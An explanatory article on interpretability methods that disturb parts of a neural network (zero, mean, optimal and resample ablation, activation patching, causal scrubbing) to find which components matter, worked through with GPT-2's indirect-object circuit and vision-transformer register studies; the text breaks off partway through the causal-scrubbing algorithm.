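# Noise injection and ablation as ways of finding which components of a neural network matter

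## What it means to remove a component from a network

Ablation and noise injection are two families of techniques for finding which parts of a neural network a behaviour depends on. A researcher disturbs the output of one part of a trained network while the network processes an input, then measures how much the final answer changes. If it changes a lot, the part probably matters for that behaviour. The techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by its internal computations. Researchers use them both to search for important parts and to test existing explanations.

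The word "ablation" comes from surgery, where it means cutting tissue away. The analogy is loose, because the later parts of a network still need an input in place of the removed part's output, and the experimenter has to choose its value.

### The residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, which is a vector (a long list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately.

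Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this architecture in a way that much later work has adopted. Each head and each MLP block reads the current vector at a position, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. At any depth it is just the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added:

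stream after the last layer = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

The network converts the last position's stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales the results to add up to one, which gives the probability of each possible next token.

A component is any part of the network whose output a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron. Its activation is the vector it outputs on a given input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, therefore count 156 components in it.

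Since the stream is a sum, leaving out a component's term is the same as setting its output to zero, and zero is a value like any other. Suppose a head outputs 9 along some direction for one kind of sentence and 11 for another. The information lies in the difference of 2. Setting the output to zero removes that difference, but it also removes a constant of about 10 that was present on every input and that later components may depend on. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call zero "an arbitrary value" for this reason, and suspect this is why their results with it were noisy.

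Training could give a network a real "off" value. Dropout, a training technique that sets random parts of the network to zero, does roughly this, because later components adapt to zero as a sign that a part carries no information. Li and Janson point out two problems. Retraining produces a different network from the one under study, and dropout encourages the same computation to be spread over many components, which makes each of them harder to study. Without retraining, removing a component always means replacing its output with some other value.

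### The running example: who gets the drink

The standard test case is a small puzzle of grammar, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues introduced. The network reads

"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower figure, 79.7% accuracy, presumably because the right name there has to beat every other token and not only the other name.

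One way to solve the puzzle is to list the names, strike out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do something close to this. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. Others, the S-inhibition heads (S for "subject"), carry the repeated name's identity and first position to the end of the sentence. Name mover heads then copy the other name to the output.

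GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but it remains useful because researchers know so much about how it does this one task. Researchers have also used the task to study newer networks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) runs five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks, including this one.

### Two ways to measure the damage

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. If "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" 12, the difference is 3, and because softmax exponentiates logits, "Mary" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "John". If disturbing a head changes the logits to 14 and 13, the difference drops to 1 and the odds to under 3 to 1. At zero the two names are equally probable, and below zero "John" is more probable. The average logit difference for GPT-2 small on IOI is 3.56.

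Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference because it suits a network whose components' outputs are added together. A head that always adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" relative to that of the other name scores 1, whatever the other components do. Its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on what the other components contribute. By their calculation, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The logit difference also ignores any component that raises both names' logits equally. But it can mislead, because it rises whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down.

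To compare experiments, researchers often rescale the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the correct answer minus its logit for a wrong one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) sets the value from the normal run to 1 and the value from a run on a corrupted version of the sentence to 0. If the logit difference is 3 in the normal run and −3 in the corrupted run, an intervention on the corrupted run that raises the difference to 0 scores 0.5.

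The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the whole output and not just two tokens. With P for the normal network's probabilities and Q for the disturbed network's, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)]

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two outputs are identical and positive otherwise. Say the normal network gives "Mary" 0.60, "John" 0.02 and everything else 0.38, and the disturbed one gives 0.30, 0.01 and 0.69. "Mary" is still 30 times as probable as "John", so the logit difference has not moved at all from 3.4. The KL divergence is 0.62 × log 2 + 0.38 × log(0.38/0.69), which is about 0.20 (assuming the other tokens keep their proportions to one another). The disturbance has hit something that makes the network expect a name at all.

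*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that KL divergence works for any next-token task, because it doesn't require choosing a right and a wrong answer in advance. The drawback, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, is that it also picks up a lot of variation that may not matter to the researcher's question. Li and Janson measure a component's importance by the average KL divergence between the normal and the disturbed network over all the inputs of a task, which they call the ablation loss gap.

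### Circuits: necessary, sufficient, faithful

A circuit is a subset of components, with the connections between them, that researchers believe is responsible for one task. The 26 heads above form the IOI circuit. To support that claim, researchers need evidence about both the heads in the circuit and everything outside it.

Components are necessary for a behaviour if removing them breaks it, and sufficient if they can reproduce it while the rest of the network is disturbed. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that neither property implies the other. Each input to an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient for the output to be on, while each input to an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary. They point out that both arrangements can appear in real transformers, since a later head may depend on an earlier one, and a backup head may be able to do the same work as another.

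In practice, necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree. Faithfulness measures the degree of sufficiency, meaning how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's output when everything else is disturbed. When Wang and colleagues disturbed all the attention heads outside their circuit but left the MLP blocks alone, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this percentage the logit difference recovered.

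Other definitions are in use, and they don't share a scale. The formula in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts a floor, the score that remains when every component is out of action:

faithfulness = (circuit − floor) / (full network − floor)

Wang and colleagues' circuit would still score 0.87 with a floor of zero, but 2.10/2.56, or 0.82, with a floor of 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead defines faithfulness as the KL divergence from the full network, and uses "sufficiency" for the circuit's accuracy by itself. A faithfulness near zero therefore indicates a close match to the full network in that paper, but a poor match when faithfulness is a ratio like the ones above.

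Researchers test whether a circuit is necessary by disturbing it and leaving the rest of the network running. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports necessity separately from faithfulness, since a circuit that can perform the task alone may still be dispensable if other components compensate for its loss. Removing any large set of components does some harm, so Li and Subramani subtract the harm from removing a random set of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, as a control.

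### What a replacement carries

All of these scores depend on what the researcher writes in place of the missing activations. Li and Janson draw two distinctions here.

An ablation is total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and partial if it can still depend on the input. Suppose a head is processing the sentence about John and Mary, and a researcher replaces its activation with the one it gave on a randomly drawn sentence, such as "After Anna and Tom went to the school, Tom gave a ring to". This ablation is total because the second sentence was chosen independently of the first. Replacing the activation with zero, or with its average over all IOI sentences, is also a total ablation.

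Now suppose the replacement comes from "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", an edited version of the original sentence. The names are different and none occurs twice, but the store, the drink and the word order are the same. This ablation is partial, because a head that responds to word order will output much the same as before. Adding noise to an activation is also partial, because the original signal is still in the mixture. A partial ablation can be hard to recognize. Wang and colleagues averaged each activation over sentences from the same template, so the average still depends on which template the input came from.

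The other distinction is between two kinds of harm, deletion, which removes true information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false or contradictory information. For example, the S-inhibition heads carry the information that John is the repeated name. If their replacement carries nothing about repetition, the network has no basis for choosing between the names, and the logit difference should fall to around zero. If the replacement comes from a sentence in which Mary is the repeated name, it directs the name movers to the wrong answer.

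Wang and colleagues ran the spoofing case. With the normal activations the logit difference was 3.55. With activations from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles it was −3.16, so the network now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". They also tried activations from sentences with unrelated names in the same positions. Those still carried the correct position of the repeated name but no longer its identity, and the difference fell only to 2.45. All six of their combinations fit a simple rule fairly well:

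logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

"Position" is 1 if that signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. "Name" takes the same values, or 0 if the signal concerns an unrelated name. Setting both to 0 would represent deleting the signals without replacing them, and the rule then gives a logit difference of zero. Wang and colleagues had no case without a position signal, so this is an extrapolation. If it holds, only about half of the fall from 3.55 to −3.16 comes from losing the correct information, and the rest comes from the false information that replaced it.

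The gap is even larger under KL divergence. Li and Janson imagine a network that assigns all its probability to one of two answers and relies on a single component to distinguish them. Deleting the component's information should make the network split its probability evenly, for a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. Inserting the activation that belongs to the other answer makes the network assign all its probability to the wrong one, so the divergence is infinite.

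Spoofing can also create a contradiction between the replacement and the information that untouched components carry, as when one head's output marks John as the repeated name and another's marks Mary. Later activations may then be off-distribution, meaning the network does not produce them on ordinary inputs, so training did not prepare it to handle them sensibly.

### Two families and four questions

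Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, its activation on another input, or a constant optimised to do as little harm as total ablation allows. Noise injection mixes random noise into an activation or an input embedding so that only part of its information gets through. The amount of noise can be fixed in advance or learned. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) learns it for each component using an information bottleneck, an objective that keeps the output intact while letting through as little information as possible.

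The methods part ways on four questions:

- Do they push the network into states that it never meets on ordinary text, so that the measured damage is partly an artefact?
- Do they pick the same components when researchers apply them to the same task?
- What does a low score mean if another component can take over the work of the disturbed one?
- Which of them can support a claim that a circuit is faithful, given that Miller and colleagues found faithfulness scores to shift with seemingly insignificant changes in how the researcher ablates?

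## Replacing a component's output with a constant: zero, the mean or the best value

The simplest replacement is a constant, which makes the component output the same vector for every input. Replacing the output with zero, the mean or the best value is therefore a total ablation, in that the output no longer depends on the input, but the three differ in how much of the component's usual output they keep.

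### What zero and the mean take away

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write a component's activation on an input x as the sum of two parts:

activation(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the component's average output over a set of inputs, and δ(x) is its deviation from that average on input x. For the head that outputs 9 or 11, μ is 10 if the two are equally common, and δ(x) is −1 or +1. Zero ablation removes both μ and δ(x), while mean ablation replaces the output with μ and so removes only δ(x).

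The two ablations therefore test different claims. If a behaviour survives zero ablation, the network can produce it without the component at all. If it survives mean ablation, the network doesn't need the component to tell one input from another, but it may still need the constant 10. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) describes zero ablation as deleting the component and mean ablation as replacing it with a bias term, a stored vector that the network adds for every input.

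Zeroing a component needs no reference data or training, and two researchers who zero the same head are running almost the same experiment, though details can differ. Li and Janson, for example, leave the first token position alone because it holds a padding token that is the same for every input, and heads may attend to it when nothing in the sentence gives a strong signal. Researchers still use zero ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to find which layers matter in a network that reconstructs images. Li and Subramani chose it for their main experiments, while conceding that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, and then re-ran those experiments with mean ablation as a check.

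### A mean over what?

Mean ablation is fully specified only when the researcher says which inputs go into the average. Suppose the head above averages 10 on IOI sentences but only 2 on ordinary web text. The extra 8 might encode that the sentence is about two people and needs a name at the end. Ablating with the IOI mean keeps that information, while ablating with the web-text mean removes most of it. A researcher could easily get two correct results, with the head looking unimportant under the IOI mean and vital under the web-text mean.

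The choice of inputs to average over varies a lot, even on the same task. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, none repeated, so their mean contains no signal that a name has occurred twice. Li and Janson used 20,000 ordinary IOI sentences, which all repeat a name, so their mean preserves a head's signal that some name has occurred twice and removes only the information about which name it was. Li and Subramani averaged over corrupted versions of each task's inputs.

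A component's output at the second word of a sentence usually differs from its output at the last word, so researchers often compute a separate mean for each position. But the final position of the longest sentence in the dataset has only one activation to average, so replacing that activation with the mean removes nothing. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all the positions beyond the length of the shortest sentence.

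### The evidence against zero

The usual objection to replacing a component's output with zero is that zero may be far from anything the component normally outputs. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the effects of the replacement can then be unrelated to the component's role. The clearest demonstration comes from image models.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has a CLS token, which gathers information about the image as a whole. Some newer models add register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image and give the network somewhere to keep global information. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, tested how far two such models depend on what their four registers contain. They replaced the registers' vectors after every layer from the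 second onwards, then measured how well simple classifiers could use the model's outputs to name the object in an image (classification) or label each patch (segmentation). These are their results for the small version of the DINOv3 model:

| Registers replaced with | Classification (%) | Segmentation (%) | Similarity of patch vectors to the normal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal run) | 62.0 | 78.5 | 1.000 |
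| Zero | 25.4 | 47.6 | 0.584 |
| Their mean over a dataset | 62.1 | 78.6 | 0.999 |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 62.0 | 78.6 | 0.998 |
| Registers from other images | 62.0 | 78.6 | 0.998 |

The last three rows show that, at least for these tasks, the model needs something register-like in those positions, but not the registers of this particular image. A researcher who saw only the zero row would instead conclude that the registers hold indispensable information about the image.

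DINOv2 with registers is a better test of the milder replacements than DINOv3, where the scores may have held up because so little changed inside the model. In DINOv2, the same replacements moved the patch vectors further from normal, to a similarity of about 0.95 or 0.96, but classification accuracy stayed between 67.0% and 67.8%, against 67.3% in the normal run. Zeroing lowered it to 48.4%.

Parodi and colleagues also ran two controls. Zeroing four random patch tokens in the small models reduced performance by at most 1 percentage point, so a zero vector isn't always destructive. Replacing the CLS token with its mean reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 categories and the same as the result of zeroing it. Mean ablation can evidently detect a component whose content matters.

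The result applies only loosely to attention heads. Zeroing a head removes one term from a sum, but Parodi and colleagues zeroed the entire vector of a register token, which the other tokens could still attend to. This is closer to filling the register with an unfamiliar value than to deleting it.

For heads, the evidence comes from the 2024 pruning study, in which García-Carrasco and colleagues wanted to extract from GPT-2 small a smaller network that could do just one task. They worked backwards from the last layer, ablating one component at a time and permanently deleting it if the KL divergence from the original network rose by less than a set threshold. One such task was to predict the third letter of an acronym, such as the O of "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer (".

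Zero ablation could remove only about 20% of the network (not counting its embedding tables) before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation removed 33%, leaving all the MLP blocks but only 2 of the 144 attention heads, and the network still got every validation example right. At the same threshold, zero ablation generally left a larger circuit than mean ablation, and its results varied more from run to run. The proposed explanation is that zeroing gives later components inputs unlike any they normally get, which makes harmless deletions look harmful.

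That explanation is plausible, but part of the gap arises because the two methods keep different things. The "two-head" circuit also contains 142 stored vectors, one for the average output of each deleted head. It shows that two heads are enough to handle what varies between acronyms when the other heads still contribute their average output. Zero ablation is a harder test, and a circuit that passes it works without the other heads.

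### Why a study of reasoning models kept zero

Park and colleagues replaced outputs with zero despite knowing these objections. They studied models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They compared "reasoning heads", which appear in a model's circuits only after that training, with heads from the base model's circuits.

A pilot experiment used mean ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Ablating five reasoning heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did ablating five base-model heads. Because mean ablation hardly separated the two groups, the later experiments used zero ablation instead.

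This isn't a very good reason by itself. The two groups may have scored alike because they matter about equally, and an ablation chosen for the contrast it produces may exaggerate the difference. Zeroing also didn't give a consistent contrast. In the main experiments on the same model, zeroing reasoning heads lowered the AMC score from 66.2 to 59.0, and zeroing base-model heads lowered it further, to 53.0. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, zeroing reasoning heads had the larger effect, lowering the score from 26.6 to 16.6, while zeroing base-model heads lowered it to 23.3. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. In a 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing either group raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 40.0 to 53.3.

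Park and colleagues' other reason is stronger. A mean has to be taken over comparable inputs, and there is no such set for open-ended mathematics. IOI sentences have nearly the same structure, so the average activation at the tenth token is meaningful. In a long solution, the five-hundredth token might fall in the middle of some algebra or in a restatement of the question, and an average over both may not resemble either.

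They also treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads when the alternative is complete removal, and they leave other ablations to future work. Even a large drop can be hard to interpret. Zeroing a group of heads from the smaller model's circuits for trivia questions reduced that model's score to 0.00 on all four benchmarks. The heads may be essential to everything the model does, or zeroing them may have left it unable to write coherent text.

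### The constant that does least harm

Li and Janson ask how well the network could have done the task, at best, without the component. Setting the component's output to zero or its mean doesn't measure this directly. They ask about the best case because any two total ablations remove all of the component's information. If one does more damage than the other, the extra damage must come from the replacement value.

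Their answer is optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that damages the output least on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises g(a)

g(a) = average over the task's inputs x of KL(normal output on x ‖ output on x with the component set to a)

The best value can differ from the mean. In a made-up example, a component outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, and a later neuron switches on whenever it receives more than 0.5. The damage is the share of inputs on which that neuron is in the wrong state.

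- The mean is 1, which is above the threshold. Mean ablation switches the neuron on for every input, which is wrong 90% of the time.
- Resample ablation writes 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, whatever the current input is. The neuron is wrong 18% of the time.
- The best constant is anything up to 0.5. It keeps the neuron off and is wrong only on the 10% of inputs where the component had something to report.

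Zero is one of the best constants here, and the mean is the worst of the three. For a component that outputs 9 or 11, zero could easily be the worst and the mean one of the best.

No other total ablation can beat 10% in this example, and Li and Janson prove that the same holds in general. The proof is short:

1. A total ablation writes some value A that is independent of the input. A may be random, as in resample ablation, or fixed, as with zero.
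2. Take all the cases in which A has a particular value a. Because A is independent of the input, the inputs in those cases are a fair sample of the whole task. The average damage in them is therefore g(a).
3. The overall damage is the average of g(A) over the possible values of A. An average can't be smaller than the smallest value that goes into it, and no value of g is smaller than g(a*).

In the example, resample ablation writes 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. Always writing 0 gives an error of 10% and always writing 10 gives 90%, so the average error under resample ablation is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%.

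Any damage beyond g(a*) is therefore due to spoofing, not deletion. Li and Janson measured this excess for the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the gap under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. If they are right, nearly nine tenths of the loss gap under zero ablation for a typical component is due to spoofing by the inserted zero.

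The mean is the best constant when the rest of the network responds linearly to the component, the strength of that response doesn't depend on the component's activation, and damage is measured as the squared distance between outputs. Optimal ablation can be seen as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks, which include every transformer.

### Finding the constant

There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson approximate it by gradient descent. They start with the component's mean and repeatedly make small changes to the constant to lower the KL divergence, using a batch of inputs each time and keeping the network's weights fixed. The proof covers only the exact minimum, but because the search starts from the mean, the result should rarely be much worse than mean ablation.

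A head in GPT-2 small computes a vector of 64 numbers, which a fixed matrix expands to the 768 numbers of the residual stream. Li and Janson train a constant to replace the 64-number vector, because a constant in the full stream could write along directions that the head can't reach. As with zero ablation, they do not ablate the padding position.

For components that matter, one suggested extension is to train a handful of constants instead of one and, for each input, use whichever harms the model's performance least. If this removes almost all the damage, the component is in effect sorting inputs into a few classes and outputting a fixed value for each.

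### Smaller circuits with lower loss

In their 2024 paper, Li and Janson use optimal ablation mainly to search for circuits. They treat a circuit as a set of connections, or edges, between components, and count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. They try to find the smallest set of edges that keeps the network's output nearly normal when all the other edges are ablated.

Some earlier search methods remove edges one by one and measure the effect each time. This is impractical with optimal ablation because the best constants depend on which other edges are missing, so every candidate circuit would need its own round of training. Li and Janson therefore wrote a search algorithm, uniform gradient sampling, that trains the circuit and the constants together.

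Each edge has a learned probability of belonging to the circuit. On each run, the algorithm uses these probabilities to set most edges fully on or fully off. For a few edges, mainly those whose membership is still uncertain, it mixes the real signal with the constant in a random proportion α between 0 and 1, and calculates how fast the loss changes as α rises. The average of this rate over α from 0 to 1 equals the difference in loss between removing the edge and keeping it, which the search needs. The equality is exact when one edge is mixed and approximate when several are. The algorithm updates a constant only on runs where the constant fully replaces an edge's signal, because the best value to mix with a signal may not be the best value to replace it.

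At 1,000 edges on the IOI task, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Some of this advantage is expected, since optimal ablation minimises the loss being compared. The proof doesn't quite guarantee it, because in these experiments each component had one optimal constant for all token positions, while mean ablation used a different mean for each position. The comparison with counterfactual ablation is more informative. Counterfactual ablation is partial and can let useful information about the input through, yet optimal ablation had lower loss while letting none through.

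Li and Janson also scored the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss than the manual one. Under the other ablations, the search found circuits with fewer edges and 84–85% lower loss. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, since experts chose the manual circuit by studying what each head does. This argument is reasonable but assumes that the experts were right.

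Li and Janson also use optimal constants to test when information reaches the last token. At that token, they replace the output of every attention layer after a given depth with an optimal constant, so no more information can reach it from the rest of the text. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, doing this from around layer 35 onwards barely changes the predictions, so almost all the information needed for them has arrived by then.

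### Can a tuned constant hide what matters?

Optimal ablation uses the constant that does least harm, so it underestimates the importance of a component whose contribution is the same for every input. Suppose a component's only role in IOI sentences is to signal that a name comes next. That signal is the same in every sentence, so a constant can reproduce it, and optimal ablation will score the component at zero. Mean ablation over IOI sentences will too. A researcher who wants to measure such contributions has to use zero ablation or widen the task to include sentences that don't end in a name.

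Another weakness is that a* is best on average, so it suits the typical input. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined the 884 of 100,000 IOI sentences in which GPT-2 small, choosing between the two names, picked the wrong one. They ran the hand-made circuit with optimal constants everywhere else. It agreed with the full network on practically every sentence that the network got right, but reproduced only 10.0% of its errors. The circuit is therefore a poor description of how the network handles these sentences, even though it answered the other 90% correctly.

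The training of the constants may partly explain this, as the 13,000 sentences used included only 135 errors. But the other ablations didn't do well either. The circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors with mean ablation and 40.6% with resample ablation, though with resample ablation it also agreed with the network less often on the sentences that the network got right (91.2%). The ablations ranked differently on a second task, predicting the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, where a small network makes errors about a third of the time. The hand-made circuit for that task reproduced 42.5% of the errors with optimal ablation, 38.9% with resample and 35.8% with mean.

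The missing errors depended on heads that the IOI circuit leaves out. When Zhang and colleagues restored some of these heads at selected positions and mean-ablated the rest, the share of errors reproduced on new sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. A head that matters in one sentence out of a hundred barely affects an average, whichever constant replaces its output.

The opposite worry is that, with enough free parameters, tuning the constants could work like retraining the network, so that almost any set of components could appear to do the task. Li and Janson tested this by training constants for random circuits of 400–500 edges. The random circuits had an average loss of 2.72, against 0.18 for a circuit found by their search, a gap of about 100 standard deviations. (They cut training short for both, but report that longer training hardly helped the random ones.) Tuning did improve the random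 circuits, which had a loss of 4.53 under mean ablation, but they were still far from working. This fits the small number of parameters being tuned, since one constant per component comes to fewer than 20,000 numbers in a network with more than 100 million.

The comparison with random circuits is an easy test to pass, however, because most random circuits probably contain no working route from the names to the answer. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants might activate a mechanism that the network has but doesn't normally use for this task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping spare mechanisms would waste capacity. That argument is weaker for GPT-2 small, whose IOI circuit includes backup heads that copy the right name when the usual name movers are disabled.

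Another objection is that a tuned constant may be a value the component never outputs, but the same is true of the mean. In the example above, the component outputs 0 or 10 and never 1. Li and Janson add that almost any replacement creates a combination of activations that the network never produces, because the other parts of a layer nearly determine the value of any one part. They prefer to judge a replacement by how much harm the unfamiliar combination does, and their constant does the least. But they measure harm by the loss at the output, which can be low even if the network didn't reach its answer in the usual way.

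*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, includes mean and optimal ablation among its baselines but bases its evaluations on activations from other inputs. The paper cites the argument that, with these activations, a component only takes values it would actually produce.

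## Replacing a component's output with one from another input

When researchers replace a component's output with a constant, the constant may be a value the component never outputs, and later parts of the network lose the variation they normally receive. Researchers avoid both problems by inserting the activation that the same component produced on another input. This technique is called activation patching, or resample ablation when it is used to remove a component.

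*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the fullest case for replacing a component's output with its output on another input. It argues that when people say a component "doesn't matter" for a task, they usually mean that the network may rely on the component's usual range of outputs, but not on which output goes with which input. They can't mean that the output has no effect at all, because replacing it with enormous numbers would wreck almost any network. Using the component's output on a random other input tests the usual meaning directly. The head that outputs 9 or 11 still outputs each about half the time, but its output no longer has anything to do with the current sentence. Mean ablation would hold it at 10, which it never outputs, and whether that helps or harms the network's answer is partly luck.

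According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), this work made resampling a common alternative to the mean.

### From a random sentence to a matched edit

To resample-ablate a head on the IOI task, a researcher

1. runs the network on a randomly drawn IOI sentence, such as the one about Anna and Tom, and saves the head's activation at every position;
2. runs it on the sentence about John and Mary, overwriting the head's activation at each position with the saved one;
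3. lets the later layers compute as usual and records the logit difference;
4. repeats this for many pairs of sentences and averages the results.

However, the two sentences may have different structures. IOI sentences come from several templates, so the fifth word may be a name in one and a verb in the other. The saved activation then carries information about the wrong word, which harms performance even if neither word matters for the task. Li and Janson found that resample ablation did relatively little damage on a task with only one template, in which the network reads "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" and should continue with a later year. The damage was relatively high on IOI, which mixes templates.

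Counterfactual ablation solves this by taking the activation from a matched edit of the original sentence. In the task about years, the only change is from 1889 to 1801, which makes almost any ending possible. For IOI, Wang and colleagues used the edit with three unrelated names. The terminology is not settled. Li and Subramani, for example, call the matched version "resample ablation".

The edit determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list several for a sentence with the names "John and Mary … John":

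| Names after the edit | What the edit changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names, but not the grammar | Where the network represents the names |
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position | The identity of the answer |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position | Identity and position together |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name occurs twice | The detection of a repeated name |
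| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All of these | All the components that matter for the task |

A head that signals only the position of the repeated name will look useless under the second edit and important under the third, and both results are correct. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, states that the edited prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses one edit that changes the letter of the correct option and another that changes its content.

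Patching from a matched input can also trace connections between components. Ordinarily, patching a head can change everything downstream. In path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, the replacement reaches only chosen targets, and the other heads keep their original activations. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching three of the heads lowered the logit difference a lot, and these turned out to be the name movers. Patching two others raised it, so those heads normally push the output away from the right name. They then patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Patching four of these earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads, lowered the logit difference.

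### The two directions of patching

The replacements so far have come from a run on the edited ("corrupted") sentence and gone into a run on the original ("clean") one. Researchers call this noising, although it involves no random noise. In denoising, they instead run the network on the corrupted sentence and put back one component's clean activation. Noising shows which components the network needs to keep its answer, and denoising shows which are enough to restore it.

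Heimersheim and Nanda's logic-gate examples of necessity and sufficiency also apply here. With an AND gate, noising finds both inputs, but denoising one input has no effect while the other is still corrupted. With an OR gate, denoising finds both inputs and noising finds neither.

They also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising picks out both words' embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because restoring its clean activation makes the earlier steps unnecessary. A successful denoising experiment can therefore miss most of a circuit.

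The choice of edit also affects how to read a denoising score. If the edit swaps the two people's roles, the wrong name gets the higher logit in the corrupted run. A patch that only removes the information about who did what then raises the logit difference to 0, which is halfway to a full recovery even though the patch restored nothing. With three unrelated names, the corrupted run starts near 0, so a large rise is better evidence that the patch carried the right answer.

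Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out how far the two directions disagree. Write Y for the logit difference:

noising effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with the component corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted run with the component clean) − Y(corrupted run)

The first minus the second is an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the network is processing the clean or the corrupted sentence. If the two contributions add up, the term is zero and both directions give the same result.

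Noising and denoising often give different results for the same component. For one name mover in GPT-2 small, denoising raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head, while noising lowered it by only 0.294. The heads that detect repetition showed the opposite pattern: noising ranked all nine of them in the top 26 of the network's 144 heads, while denoising ranked only one of them that high. This is probably because the corrupted sentences contained three unrelated names. A name mover's clean activation already encodes "Mary", but restoring the signal that a name has occurred twice can't produce "Mary" when neither Mary nor John is in the sentence.

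Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two directions was 0.509 with unrelated names and 0.919 when the edit only swapped the two names. In GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15 with unrelated names. Close edits make the directions agree, but they can hide components. With swapped names, all four induction heads (which help detect the repeated name) rank below the top 26 under noising, including one that ranks second with unrelated names. It seems better to run both directions and report the disagreement than to choose an edit that removes it.

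### Causal scrubbing

Most patching experiments test whether a component matters. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests a full explanation of what each component represents by simultaneously making every replacement that the explanation permits. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

Suppose a network reads three numbers, and a researcher believes that component A checks whether the first is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D reports whether either check succeeded. When the input is (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), since 8 is also above 3. The replacement for D's activation can come from any input whose first or second number is above 3. Anything irrelevant under this explanation, such as the third number, can come from any input.

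The algorithm applies this recursively:

1. Choose a reference input and start at the network's output.
2. For each component that feeds into the output and has a role in the explanation, randomly choose another input on which that role has the same value. For the remaining components, choose any input at random.
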